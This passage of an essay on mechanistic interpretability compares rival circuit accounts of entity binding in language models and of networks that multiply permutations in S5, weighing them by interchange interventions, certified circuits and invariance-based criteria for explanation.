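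Connections found in only one condition raised accuracy in the others by 81 to 97 per cent as much as in their own. When Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped activations between runs with rare and common tokens, the interchange accuracy was at least 94 per cent in every model but the smallest. The same tests detected a difference in small networks trained to use two separate rules. Token frequency therefore seems to matter little to how these models copy, but it affected how well some circuits performed. In the largest model, circuits found with common tokens reached 72 per cent accuracy on rare ones, while circuits found with rare tokens reached 92 per cent on common ones, apparently because the common-token circuits were smaller.

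The study's results also depended on how components were disabled. In the largest model, adding the connections specific to one condition to those shared by all five raised accuracy by 76 percentage points when the remaining components received activations from another prompt, by 14 points when they received average activations, and by 0.4 points when they received zeros.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to make the search itself less dependent on the examples. They delete each example at random with probability p, search for a circuit among those that remain, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit only if more than a fraction τ of the searches would select it. The component is then certain, with 99.9 per cent confidence, to stay in the circuit after any r changes to the examples, where r is

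> log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For images, they usually set τ to 0.95 and p to 0.6. The formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing a single example. Larger sets of examples allow guarantees for up to 59 changes.

This procedure removed neurons that responded to hands and wrists from a circuit for digital watches. On a collection of unusually difficult photographs, certified circuits recognized 94 per cent of the images, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary circuits and 7 per cent for the full network. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so one that answered "watch" to everything would have scored 100 per cent on watches. A circuit that gets these images right also doesn't explain why the full network gets them wrong. The guarantee is about which circuit the search will find, not the changes under which an account of that circuit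 would hold.

All these scores are averages over a choice of inputs and interventions. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) requires researchers to state both choices, and provides confidence intervals that stay valid even if they check the results repeatedly and stop early. An account's score from swapping a tenth of its variables at random is evidence for a different claim than its score from swapping half of them.

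### When almost any algorithm fits

In the toy network, we matched each variable to particular activations. Larger networks often spread information over many activations, so researchers usually convert the activations into new coordinates first. The conversion is normally linear, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. Researchers then swap some of these coordinates between two runs and convert the result back into activations.

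Sutter and colleagues proved that if the conversion can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to almost any network that performs the task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activations that would produce it.

In rough outline, the new coordinates can represent anything that can be calculated from the input, including the algorithm's variables, because the activations identify the input. After a swap, the coordinates usually form a combination that no ordinary input produces. We are therefore free to choose a conversion that sends that combination to activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. If an ordinary input does produce the combination, the output is already right because the network performs the task.

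Flexible conversions also work in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear conversions to match the ABBA algorithm to Pythia models and reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy, even with untrained models, whose weights were random. They also reached over 80 per cent with an untrained network on a pair-comparison task like the toy network's. However, an algorithm that stored the first input stayed at about 50 per cent, probably because the conversion was not flexible enough.

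This result could make range of invariance useless for ranking circuit accounts. If we can choose any conversion, every algorithm that gives the right ordinary outputs holds under every interchange intervention, so all such accounts have the same range and the subset test can't rank one above another. Redescribing a ball's speed as kinetic energy changed the lengths of ranges, but any range that was contained in another stayed contained in it. A flexible conversion is a more serious problem because it changes which interventions count as changing one variable and leaving the others alone.

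Although these swaps change much more in the network than the variable X, that doesn't disqualify them as interventions. M4 requires only that the other causes of Y stay the same, and in the new coordinates they do. Woodward's definition determines whether a process intervenes on a given variable but leaves the choice of variables open. Franklin-Hall used the same freedom when she described the pigeon's target as either scarlet or cyan.

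The ranking therefore needs a restriction on the conversions. The strictest option is to match variables only to individual neurons, but this would rule out accounts of information spread over many neurons. A common compromise is to allow linear conversions as well, which separates accounts that would tie under unrestricted conversions. In the experiments on pairs, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with linear conversions but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear ones.

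Linear conversions can still mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model in which an activation n determines whether the next verb is singular or plural, and another activation g registers the subject's gender but affects nothing. With invented numbers, let n be −1 for singular and 1 for plural, let g be −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and use n + g and n − g as the new coordinates:

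| Run | n | g | n + g | n − g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −2 | −3 | 1 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | −1 | 2 | 1 | −3 | is |
| Base with n + g from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | are |

The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender determines the verb's number. This false account is easy to refute, because changing "man" to "woman" in the text does not change the verb. A false account that also predicted the ordinary outputs correctly would be harder to refute. They found such spurious variables in real language models using linear conversions, both for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition.

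Another restriction is to fix the conversion before testing it on new inputs. The non-linear conversions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* no longer gave high accuracy when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. If the conversion counts as part of the account, an account that needs a new conversion for every set of names has a narrow range, and the subset test can rank it below one that does not. This remedy seems the most natural because it requires the account to hold under more changes instead of limiting in advance how a network may represent information.

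It also means that rival accounts should face the same restrictions. If one account holds over a wider range but only with a more complicated conversion, we would have to decide how much added complexity the wider range justifies. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do this.

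## Two accounts of how language models retrieve paired items

A language model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" answers "Ann". The pairing of Ann with pie exists only in the prompt, so the model has to work it out while reading. Researchers call this entity binding and have proposed two main accounts of how models do it, one of which extends the other.

### Retrieval by position

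In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model tags "Ann" and "pie" with the same abstract identifier. To answer the question, it looks for the name that shares pie's identifier. Later studies found that these identifiers record order. On the resulting positional account, the model works out that pie is in the second pair and then returns the name from the second pair. In canonical form:

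> P = 2
>
> Y = the name in pair P
>
> Therefore Y = Ann

P is a quantity inside the model, so an interchange intervention can change it. If the intervention sets P to 1, the account predicts that the model will answer "Pete".

The best evidence for this account comes from very short lists. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one base story the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the correct answer was coffee. The source story reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, so the correct answer to the same question was the first drink, tea. The researchers copied the last token's activations from the source run into the base run at a single layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At any layer from 34 to 52, this changed the answer to beer,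 the first drink in the base story, which neither run had given as its answer. If the activations had carried the character's name instead of a position, the answer would have remained coffee.

The evidence from longer lists is weaker. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama 2 lists of seven items in seven boxes. They found a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to order, and moved the activations for the first box along it in equal steps. One list was coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Six steps should have changed the model's answer for the first box from coffee to each of the other items in turn. The model instead answered stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, repeating the map and skipping the coat.

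Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, also studied seven boxes and found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that passes on the position of the box in question. However, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, point out that in both studies of seven pairs, position alone poorly predicted the model's answers after an intervention.

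### Three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models combine position with two other kinds of information. They call each clause that links some items, such as "Ann loves pie", a group, and distinguish three mechanisms:

- The **positional** mechanism stores the number of the group that the question is about, and retrieves the answer from that group.
- The **lexical** mechanism stores the item named in the question, and retrieves the answer from the group that contains this item.
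- The **reflexive** mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, and follows it to the place where the answer appears in the text.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In "Ann loves pie", the model processes "Ann" before it reaches "pie", so the activations for "Ann" can't contain any record of pie. If the question is who loves pie, the lexical mechanism therefore can't find "Ann" by matching "pie". But the model can copy a pointer to "Ann" forwards to "pie", from there to the word "pie" in the question, and then to the last token. If the question is what Ann loves, the lexical mechanism can work, because the activations for "pie" can contain a record of Ann.

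Normally the three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues constructed pairs of prompts like these:

- **Base:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves.
- **Source:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. The question is what Ann loves.

Without any intervention, the model answers the base question with "tea". Copying the activations at the last token from the source run into the base run can have four results:

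| Mechanism that determines the answer | Information from the source | Answer in the base run |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | Pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None, because the swap has no effect | None | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked whether the swap had simply copied a finished answer, since "pie" is also the correct answer to the source question. They replaced "pie" in the source with "cod", which doesn't appear in the base prompt. A copied answer would still come out as "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have no target there. Swapping at the layer they had chosen for their experiments did not make the model answer "cod", but swapping one layer later did. This suggests that the activations contain a pointer first and the answer only afterwards.

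### Lists of twenty groups

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the experiment on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote ten tasks about things like boxes, musicians and laboratory experiments. They tested all nine models on two of the tasks, and two models on all ten. Most prompts contained 20 groups, usually of three items each.

In each model, they intervened at the last layer before the model retrieved the answer. In the smallest Gemma model, the information needed for retrieval builds up at the last token in layers 16 to 18, so they used layer 18.

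When the source pointed to the first or last group, this model nearly always gave the answer that the positional mechanism predicts. In the middle of the list, it did so only about 20 per cent of the time. Many of its other answers came from groups close to the predicted one, as if its information about position were only approximate. The rest mostly followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism. The reflexive mechanism had more influence when the answer came first in its group, as a name usually does, and the lexical mechanism had more when the answer came last. The other models showed the same pattern, although position was more reliable in the larger Qwen models.

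A list of 20 groups is also a longer text than a list of three, so the text's length might have made position unreliable. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to shorter lists until they were as long as the lists of 20. The results changed only slightly, so the number of groups seems to matter more than the length of the text.

### The combined formula

Gur-Arieh and colleagues express the combined account as a formula that gives each group i a score. Let p, l and r be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score is

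> S(i) = A × N(i) + B (only if i = l) + C (only if i = r)

N is a bell curve centred on p, so groups near p also receive some of the positional score. B has a separate value for each possible l, and C has one for each possible r. The width of the bell curve is

> σ = α(p/n)² + β(p/n) + γ

where n is the number of groups. The model's probability of choosing the item from group i is then proportional to e raised to the power S(i).

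For the example with Ann and Tim, p is 2, l is 1 and r is 3. With the invented values A = 5, B = 2, C = 1 and σ = 1, the formula gives:

| Answer | Positional score | Lexical score | Reflexive score | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | 1.21 | 2 | 0 | 3.21 | 58% |
| jam | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 17% |
| pie | 1.21 | 0 | 1 | 2.21 | 21% |
| tea | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 3% |

Without an intervention, all three mechanisms point to the fourth group. Tea then has a score of 4.99 and a probability of 96 per cent, whereas the positional score alone would give it a probability of 56 per cent. The formula therefore shows how a model can answer reliably even though its information about position is vague.

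To find the actual values, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r in a list of 20, and averaged the model's probabilities for each combination. They fitted the formula to 70 per cent of the combinations and tested it on combinations they had held back. Their similarity score is 1 if the predicted and actual probabilities are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. For the smallest Gemma model on the task about musicians, the scores were:

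| Formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| All three, but with an exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Only an approximate position | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
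| Only an exact position | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the combined formula's average score of 0.95 as 95 per cent agreement, but this does not mean the formula predicts 95 per cent of the answers, since treating every group as equally likely already scores about 0.5. The original positional account, which uses only an exact position, scores slightly lower than that. This comparison is a little unfair, because the measure heavily penalizes an account that assigns all the probability to one answer and is often wrong. Allowing the position to be approximate raises the account's score considerably, but the combined formula still scores higher.

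The researchers also made the prompts more like ordinary text. Varying the wording of each group made no noticeable difference. Adding irrelevant sentences between the groups made little difference, even when this made the text ten times as long. But with about 10,000 tokens of such sentences, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and the model had almost no information about position in the first half of the list, except for the first group. All three mechanisms still operate in longer texts, but their relative importance changes. The researchers did not fit the formula to these texts, and the values for a short text would probably be wrong for a long one.

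### Ranking the two accounts

Both accounts are meant to explain the same outcome, such as the model answering "tea". Both are right about what the model does without an intervention, so to rank them we have to compare the interventions under which they hold.

In a list of two or three pairs, the positional account correctly predicts what happens when an intervention changes the position, so it easily meets the minimum for an explanation. In a list of 20 groups, it holds near the beginning and the end, but its range has a large gap in the middle. Tolerating small errors doesn't close this gap, because an answer from the neighbouring group is close in position but is still the wrong word, such as "jam" instead of "ale".

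The combined formula covers the middle of the list as well. Near the beginning and the end, the fitted bell curve is narrow, so the combined formula makes nearly the same predictions as the positional account. For lists of 20, the range of the positional account therefore seems to lie inside that of the combined account, much as Woodward thought the range of the ideal gas law lies inside that of the van der Waals equation. The published scores are averages over many combinations of p, l and r, so the simpler positional account could still be more accurate for a few combinations, though this would hardly change the ranking.

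A defender of the positional account might object that these experiments don't isolate position, because copying all the activations at the last token also changes the item named in the question and the pointer. If those two also affect the answer, the swap violates condition M4 for an intervention on position, which requires the other causes to stay the same. But in that case position is not the only cause of the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried sources whose lexical or reflexive information referred to something missing from the base prompt. The model then relied on position, and its answers were still scattered around the predicted group. Position is therefore unreliable in the middle of a long list even when nothing competes with it.

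The combined account is also deeper in the way Hitchcock and Woodward consider most fundamental. For the positional account, the number of groups and the relevant group's place in the list are background conditions that determine whether it holds. In the combined formula, p and n determine the width of the bell curve, and the weights B and C depend on the groups that the other mechanisms point to. So we can use the formula to predict how the model's answers would change if the relevant group were in the middle of the list instead of at the end.

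Although the formula includes the number of groups as a variable, the researchers fitted it only to lists of 20. The width of its bell curve depends on p/n, which is about the same for the second group of three as for the thirteenth of 20. The same values of α, β and γ would therefore make position about as vague in a list of three as in the middle of a list of 20, although position is much more reliable in short lists. To cover short lists, we would have to replace the published values, just as the van der Waals equation needs new values of a and b for each gas. The general form of the combined account does cover short lists, because it turns into the positional account when the bell curve is very narrow and there are no lexical or reflexive scores.

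The answer's position within its group also remains a background condition, because the researchers fitted the formula separately for each position. They can at least explain why position matters, since a token cannot attend to later tokens.

### One generalization or three

All three mechanisms in the combined account can affect the same answer, so the account does more than join three separate generalizations. In the example with Ann and Tim, we need all three scores to calculate the probability of any one answer. By contrast, adding a gas law to Galileo's law doesn't deepen the explanation of a stone's fall, because the gas law makes no difference to how long the stone takes to fall. Removing the positional mechanism lowers the formula's similarity score wherever the answer stands in its group. Removing the lexical mechanism matters a great deal if the answer comes last but makes almost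 no difference if it comes first. Removing the reflexive mechanism matters a great deal if the answer comes first but makes little difference if it comes last.

The mechanisms also interact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that when the lexical and positional mechanisms point to nearby groups, the lexical effect becomes stronger and the positional effect weaker. When the lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to nearby groups, the lexical effect becomes weaker. The formula only adds the scores, so it leaves out these interactions, but they are further evidence that the three mechanisms belong in a single explanation.

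Another way of combining accounts is closer to a mere conjunction. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) assign each input to one of several algorithms. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In the middle layers, no single account of the order of addition was fully accurate. A combined account might be that the network starts with the first two numbers if the first number is at most 3, but with the last two if the first number is between 4 and 6. Their procedure looks for the largest set of inputs on which each algorithm reaches a chosen level of accuracy. It assigns the remaining inputs to a trivial account that leaves the intermediate steps unspecified.

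In another experiment, GPT-2 evaluated logical expressions. No single algorithm described the network with perfect accuracy on more than about half of the inputs, but one combination of two algorithms did so on 75 per cent. The combination has a wider range, but each algorithm still explains only the inputs assigned to it. Unless there is an independent reason for the network to switch algorithms between those inputs, the combination is little more than a list of cases in which each algorithm works. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite this method as the model for theirs, but their formula uses all three mechanisms for every input.

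### Accuracy or depth

For lists of 20 groups, the combined formula has 44 adjustable numbers: 20 values each for B and C, and one each for A, α, β and γ. With so many, it might merely describe the data more accurately, like a line fitted to measurements of plants. The researchers' test on held-back combinations shows that the formula also predicts data it wasn't fitted to, but those combinations came from the same task and the same length of list.

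The table of scores allows a rough comparison between the gain from adding new variables and the gain from describing position more accurately. When the answer comes first in its group, exact position alone scores 0.42. Adding the lexical and reflexive mechanisms raises the score to 0.86, and then making the position approximate raises it to 0.95. In the opposite order, making the position approximate raises the score to 0.69, and then adding the two mechanisms raises it to 0.95. The new variables' share of the improvement therefore depends on the order, but it is substantial either way.

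The new variables also let us answer questions that the positional account can't answer correctly, whatever the exact weights. Suppose the source names Ann, and we move Ann from the first group of the base prompt to the fifth. The answer favoured by the lexical mechanism moves with her. According to the positional account, moving her should make no difference as long as the position copied from the source stays the same. The weights determine only how often the model follows each mechanism. The three mechanisms therefore seem to add depth, while the fitted weights mostly add accuracy.

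The bell curve is harder to classify because it describes the positional mechanism's errors more accurately but also has some independent support. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a group's position from the model's activations, the first and last groups were easy to identify, but those in the middle overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of groups. This suggests that the model represents the middle positions less distinctly, and that the curve does more than improve the fit.

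### Changes in training

Both accounts treat the model's training as a background condition, and the positional account still holds under some changes in that training. Prakash and Rott Shaham's group tested their circuit for seven boxes on three versions of Llama-7B further trained on conversations or arithmetic. On its own, the circuit achieved between 88 and 97 per cent of each full model's accuracy, and its parts still passed on the position of the box. These percentages measure how well the circuit does the task, not how well position predicts the model's answers after an intervention.

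Other kinds of training make more difference. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to answer questions about up to eight coloured shapes. After training on text alone, the network relied almost entirely on position, and its accuracy on longer lists was 37.2 per cent. The researchers then trained it on pictures of the shapes, where an object's location does not help identify the answer. The network switched mainly to lexical retrieval and continued to use it after the researchers added text back to the training data. Its accuracy on longer lists of text rose to 69.5 per cent, although it had never trained on more than eight objects.

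The positional account therefore described this network correctly at one stage of training but not at a later one. The combined formula could describe both stages, but only with different weights for each. Buzeta and colleagues found a smaller shift of the same kind in released models. The ratio of lexical to positional answers rose from 1.82 in Qwen 3 to 2.46 in the version that also handles images, but the corresponding increase for Qwen 2.5 was only from 1.22 to 1.28.

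Which mechanism a model relies on most also depends on the network's design. Most language models use a method called RoPE to give attention heads information about the distance between tokens. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the swap experiment on 22 models. In all 13 models that use RoPE throughout, the positional mechanism accounted for the most answers. In all nine models that vary RoPE between layers or omit it from some, the lexical or reflexive mechanism accounted for the most.

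These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models trained the same way. One used RoPE in every layer. In another, half of the layers could attend to only the previous 128 tokens, and only these layers used RoPE. This change reduced the share of positional answers from 17.6 to 10 per cent and raised the share of lexical ones from 56.6 to 68.6 per cent. Limiting the attention range of half of the layers while keeping RoPE in all of them did not have this effect.

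The two studies disagree about the text-only Qwen 3 models. Buzeta and colleagues found more lexical than positional answers, whereas Enouen and Galhotra found the reverse in all four sizes they tested. The difference may come from the choice of tasks or layers. If so, the weights depend on conditions that the combined formula doesn't include.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) looked for the conditions under which binding identifiers develop. They trained small networks on prompts with two pairs, then swapped the identifiers inside the network. With varied training data, the swap always changed the answer to the item from the other pair. It did so 44 per cent of the time when every word appeared in training only as a name or only as an attribute, and 23 per cent of the time when the vocabulary had just five words. A network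 without attention developed identifiers as readily as a standard one.

Li and Webb conclude that whether a network develops identifiers depends on the diversity of the data and not on the network's design. This is compatible with Enouen and Galhotra's results, which concern the mechanism a network mainly uses in a long list. With only two pairs, an abstract identifier is also hard to tell apart from a position.

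So neither account holds in full detail when training and design change in these ways. The combined account does better because the same three mechanisms appear in many different models. But if we can choose new weights for every model, the formula will fit a wide variety of behaviour without predicting any of it. A deeper account would include the training data and the network's design as variables and state how they determine the weights. The 2026 studies identify some of these variables but don't yet state how they determine the weights.

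The three mechanisms may also fail to cover some models. Enouen and Galhotra also tested three models that replace most of their attention layers with other components. In two of them, nearly half of the answers matched none of the mechanisms' predictions, though some of these could be near misses by the positional mechanism, which occur in ordinary models too. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that models can store information about the current entity and the previous one at the same token, but that the models tested made only limited use of the information about the previous one. Newer frontier models can do a task that seems to require more than this, so they may bind entities in more sophisticated ways.

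## Rival accounts of networks that multiply group elements

The two accounts of paired items were easy to rank because one extends the other. Researchers have published contradictory accounts of a much smaller kind of network, which learns to combine rearrangements of five objects.

### Composing permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of objects in a row. If we start with the row A B C, exchange the first two objects and then reverse the row, we get B A C and then C A B. If we reverse the row before exchanging the first two objects, we get C B A and then B C A, so the order matters. Either way, the two steps together have the same effect as a single permutation, and another permutation can undo it. Roughly speaking, these properties make the permutations a group, and mathematicians call combining two of them multiplication.

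Five objects have 120 permutations, which form the group S5, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to multiply. The network receives a label for each permutation in a pair and has to pick the label of their product. Nothing in the labels shows what the permutations do. Let P be the permutation we carry out first and Q the one we carry out next. The network gives every candidate answer C a score

> score(C) = b(C) + u1(C) × max(0, p1(P) + q1(Q)) + u2(C) × max(0, p2(P) + q2(Q)) + ...

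and chooses the candidate with the highest score. Each of the 128 neurons contributes one product to this sum. Training sets the values of b and of every p, q and u.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. We can write a permutation of five objects as a five-by-five matrix of zeros and ones, with a one in row i and column j if the permutation moves the object in place j to place i. Multiplying two such matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their product.

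On their account, the network looks up the matrices for P and Q and multiplies them. It compares the product with each candidate by multiplying the product by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adding up the numbers on the diagonal, a sum called the trace. For the five-by-five matrices, the trace is the number of objects that the product and the candidate put in the same place. It is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other.

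The networks seem to use smaller representations, called irreducible because they cannot be broken down further. One of them, the standard representation, has four-by-four matrices whose traces are one lower than those of the five-by-five matrices. Another assigns 1 to permutations made up of an even number of exchanges and −1 to those made up of an odd number. In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the traces of these two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in scores. When they removed the product's standard matrix from the hidden layer, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 it would get by rating all 120 candidates equally.

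In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same kind and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the representation by 1 and −1. They concluded that most neurons detect membership in cosets, such as the set of 24 permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

Whether the product of P and Q belongs to this coset depends on two places. P moves the object in place 5 to some place k, and Q brings to place 1 whatever is in some place m. The product moves the object from place 5 to place 1 exactly when k and m are the same. In an example that Stander and colleagues give, the neuron's values are:

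| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of P if this place is k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution of Q if this place is m | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The contributions add up to 2(k − m), so they cancel exactly when the product belongs to the coset. If the sum is positive, the product can't be one of the 24 permutations in the coset, and the neuron lowers their scores relative to the others. If the sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero, and the network needs another neuron to detect that the product lies outside the coset. The 25 combinations of starting and final place are together enough to identify any permutation.

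Stander and colleagues can also explain why the scores resemble traces. A candidate scores higher the more cosets of this kind it shares with the product, and the number of shared cosets is the trace of the five-by-five matrix. Both accounts include this final count, but they differ on how the network computes it.

### The same five numbers in every neuron

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a pattern that both earlier studies had missed. In the example neuron, Q contributes one of five numbers, v1 to v5 (4, 2, 0, −2 and −4), and P contributes one of them with its sign reversed. In the simplest case, there is one neuron for each of the 25 combinations of starting place and final place, and all 25 neurons use the same five numbers. These numbers are the positions, along a single direction, of five evenly spaced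 points in four-dimensional space. The group's matrices only rearrange these points.

With shared numbers, we can work out why the right answer always wins. Every wrong candidate is what we would get by making some extra rearrangement between P and Q. If the extra rearrangement moves the object in place k to place w(k), the neurons lower the candidate's score by

> max(0, vw(1) − v1) + max(0, vw(2) − v2) + ... + max(0, vw(5) − v5)

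apart from an amount that is the same for all candidates. For the right answer there is no extra rearrangement, so every term is zero. For any other candidate, at least one object moves to a place with a higher number, provided that the five numbers are all different, so the penalty is greater than zero. P and Q do not appear in the formula, which means that checking a single pair is enough to check all 14,400.

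With the numbers from the example, the penalties and the traces of the standard representation are:

| Extra rearrangement | Trace | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None (the right answer) | 4 | 0 |
| Exchange places 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exchange places 1 and 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Move every object one place along, and the last to place 1 | −1 | 8 |

Wu and colleagues object that the coset account requires the contributions to cancel when the product belongs to the coset but doesn't determine their values otherwise. If each neuron had its own five numbers, a wrong candidate might receive no penalty. They also object that the matrix account treats the hidden layer as a black box, because it doesn't show how adding two numbers and replacing negative sums with zero could multiply matrices.

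Their account also explains why, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest set of points that the standard representation exchanges has five members, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other representation's smallest set has ten members, so its complete circuit needs 100.

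### Proofs of accuracy

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that prove a minimum accuracy for a given network. Each program builds an idealized network that follows the account exactly, and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores every other candidate. It then finds an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must also be right.

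They trained 100 networks on S5. Testing every pair took 2.2 seconds per network and gave an average accuracy of 100 per cent. The program based on their own account took 0.75 seconds per network and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 per cent. For the 55 networks that fitted the account, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7 per cent. In the other 45, the five numbers varied between neurons or some of the required neurons were missing. The program based on cosets could not guarantee any accuracy for any network.

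A high guarantee is strong evidence for an account, because the program can provide one only if the real weights are close to the idealized ones. For the same reason, the real and idealized networks should respond similarly to many internal interventions, although Wu and colleagues calculate guarantees only for ordinary inputs. A guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against an account because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, their program may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions about whatever the coset account leaves open.

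### Interventions that could settle the dispute

All three accounts predict the right answer for every pair, and a fully trained network gives it, so we can't rank them by changing P or Q. The bare statement that the network outputs the product would do equally well on that test. The accounts differ in what they claim about quantities inside the network, so we have to intervene on those quantities. If an account is wrong about them, its variables do not have the values it assigns them, so it fails to meet Hitchcock and Woodward's minimum for an explanation, rather than just being shallower than its rivals.

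Stander and colleagues did intervene on their networks, and the results were as they expected. Wu and colleagues then repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where the count starts again from zero after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets that a neuron could usefully detect. The accuracies were:

| Intervention | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
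| Exchange the tables for P and Q | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both contributions | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Output the size of the sum, ignoring its sign | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add random noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add random noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Stander and colleagues argued that the matrix account could not explain why ignoring the sign improves the network. The same change also reduces the loss for addition modulo 53, so the improvement is not specific to cosets. Each intervention has the same kind of effect in both columns, so we can't tell from these results which algorithm a network uses.

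The experiments also test only a prediction about whether the network will keep working, as does removing the product's matrix from the hidden layer. Chughtai and colleagues went further and replaced neurons with the exact matrix entries, which reduced the loss by 70 per cent. But they used the entries for the correct product, so the account predicted no change in the answer, and the replacement was not a testing intervention.

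A more informative experiment would be an interchange intervention on a few neurons. Suppose that k and m are both 4, so the right answer moves the object from place 5 to place 1. In the neuron for this move, we replace Q's contribution with that of a permutation with a different m. With the example's numbers, Wu and colleagues' account predicts that the scores of the 24 permutations in the coset will fall by 4 if the new m is 2, by 2 if it is 3, and not at all if it is 5. On the matrix account, the nearest equivalent is changing one entry of the product's matrix from one to zero, which should lower the scores by the same amount in every case. The coset account predicts which scores can fall but not by how much. None of the experiments described above makes such a swap.

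Any ranking is provisional without this experiment. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's values fit both earlier descriptions of individual neurons exactly when they come from a set of points like theirs. For the 55 networks that fit, their account therefore keeps what is right in both descriptions and also describes how the neurons work together. The coset account seems true but shallower, because it has genuine variables but doesn't give the amounts.

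The matrix account is harder to classify. If the hidden layer only compares numbers, it doesn't multiply matrices, and that step of the account doesn't meet the minimum requirement for an explanation. But Chughtai and colleagues could recover the product's matrix from the hidden layer almost exactly, so the matrix may be a genuine variable even if they are wrong about how the network produces it.

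In the remaining 45 networks, individual neurons still fit both earlier descriptions, but nobody has a complete account of how the neurons combine. The neuron-level descriptions therefore apply to more networks than Wu and colleagues' account does, but this wider scope does not by itself make them deeper.

### Confirmation and revision since 2025

Later research supports parts of all three accounts. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, in a simplified setting, each neuron almost certainly settles on a single irreducible representation. They also proved that the neuron's values take the form Wu and colleagues had observed, in which each value comes from projecting a matrix onto single directions. The proof assumes that neurons square their input and that training covers every pair of group elements. It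 doesn't show that the directions form a small set of points that the group permutes, which Wu and colleagues need for their guarantee.

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied networks that multiply longer sequences of elements. They proved that two-layer networks starting from very small weights learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the elements. Their result also suggests that representations are the right units for describing what such networks learn, whether or not the networks multiply matrices.

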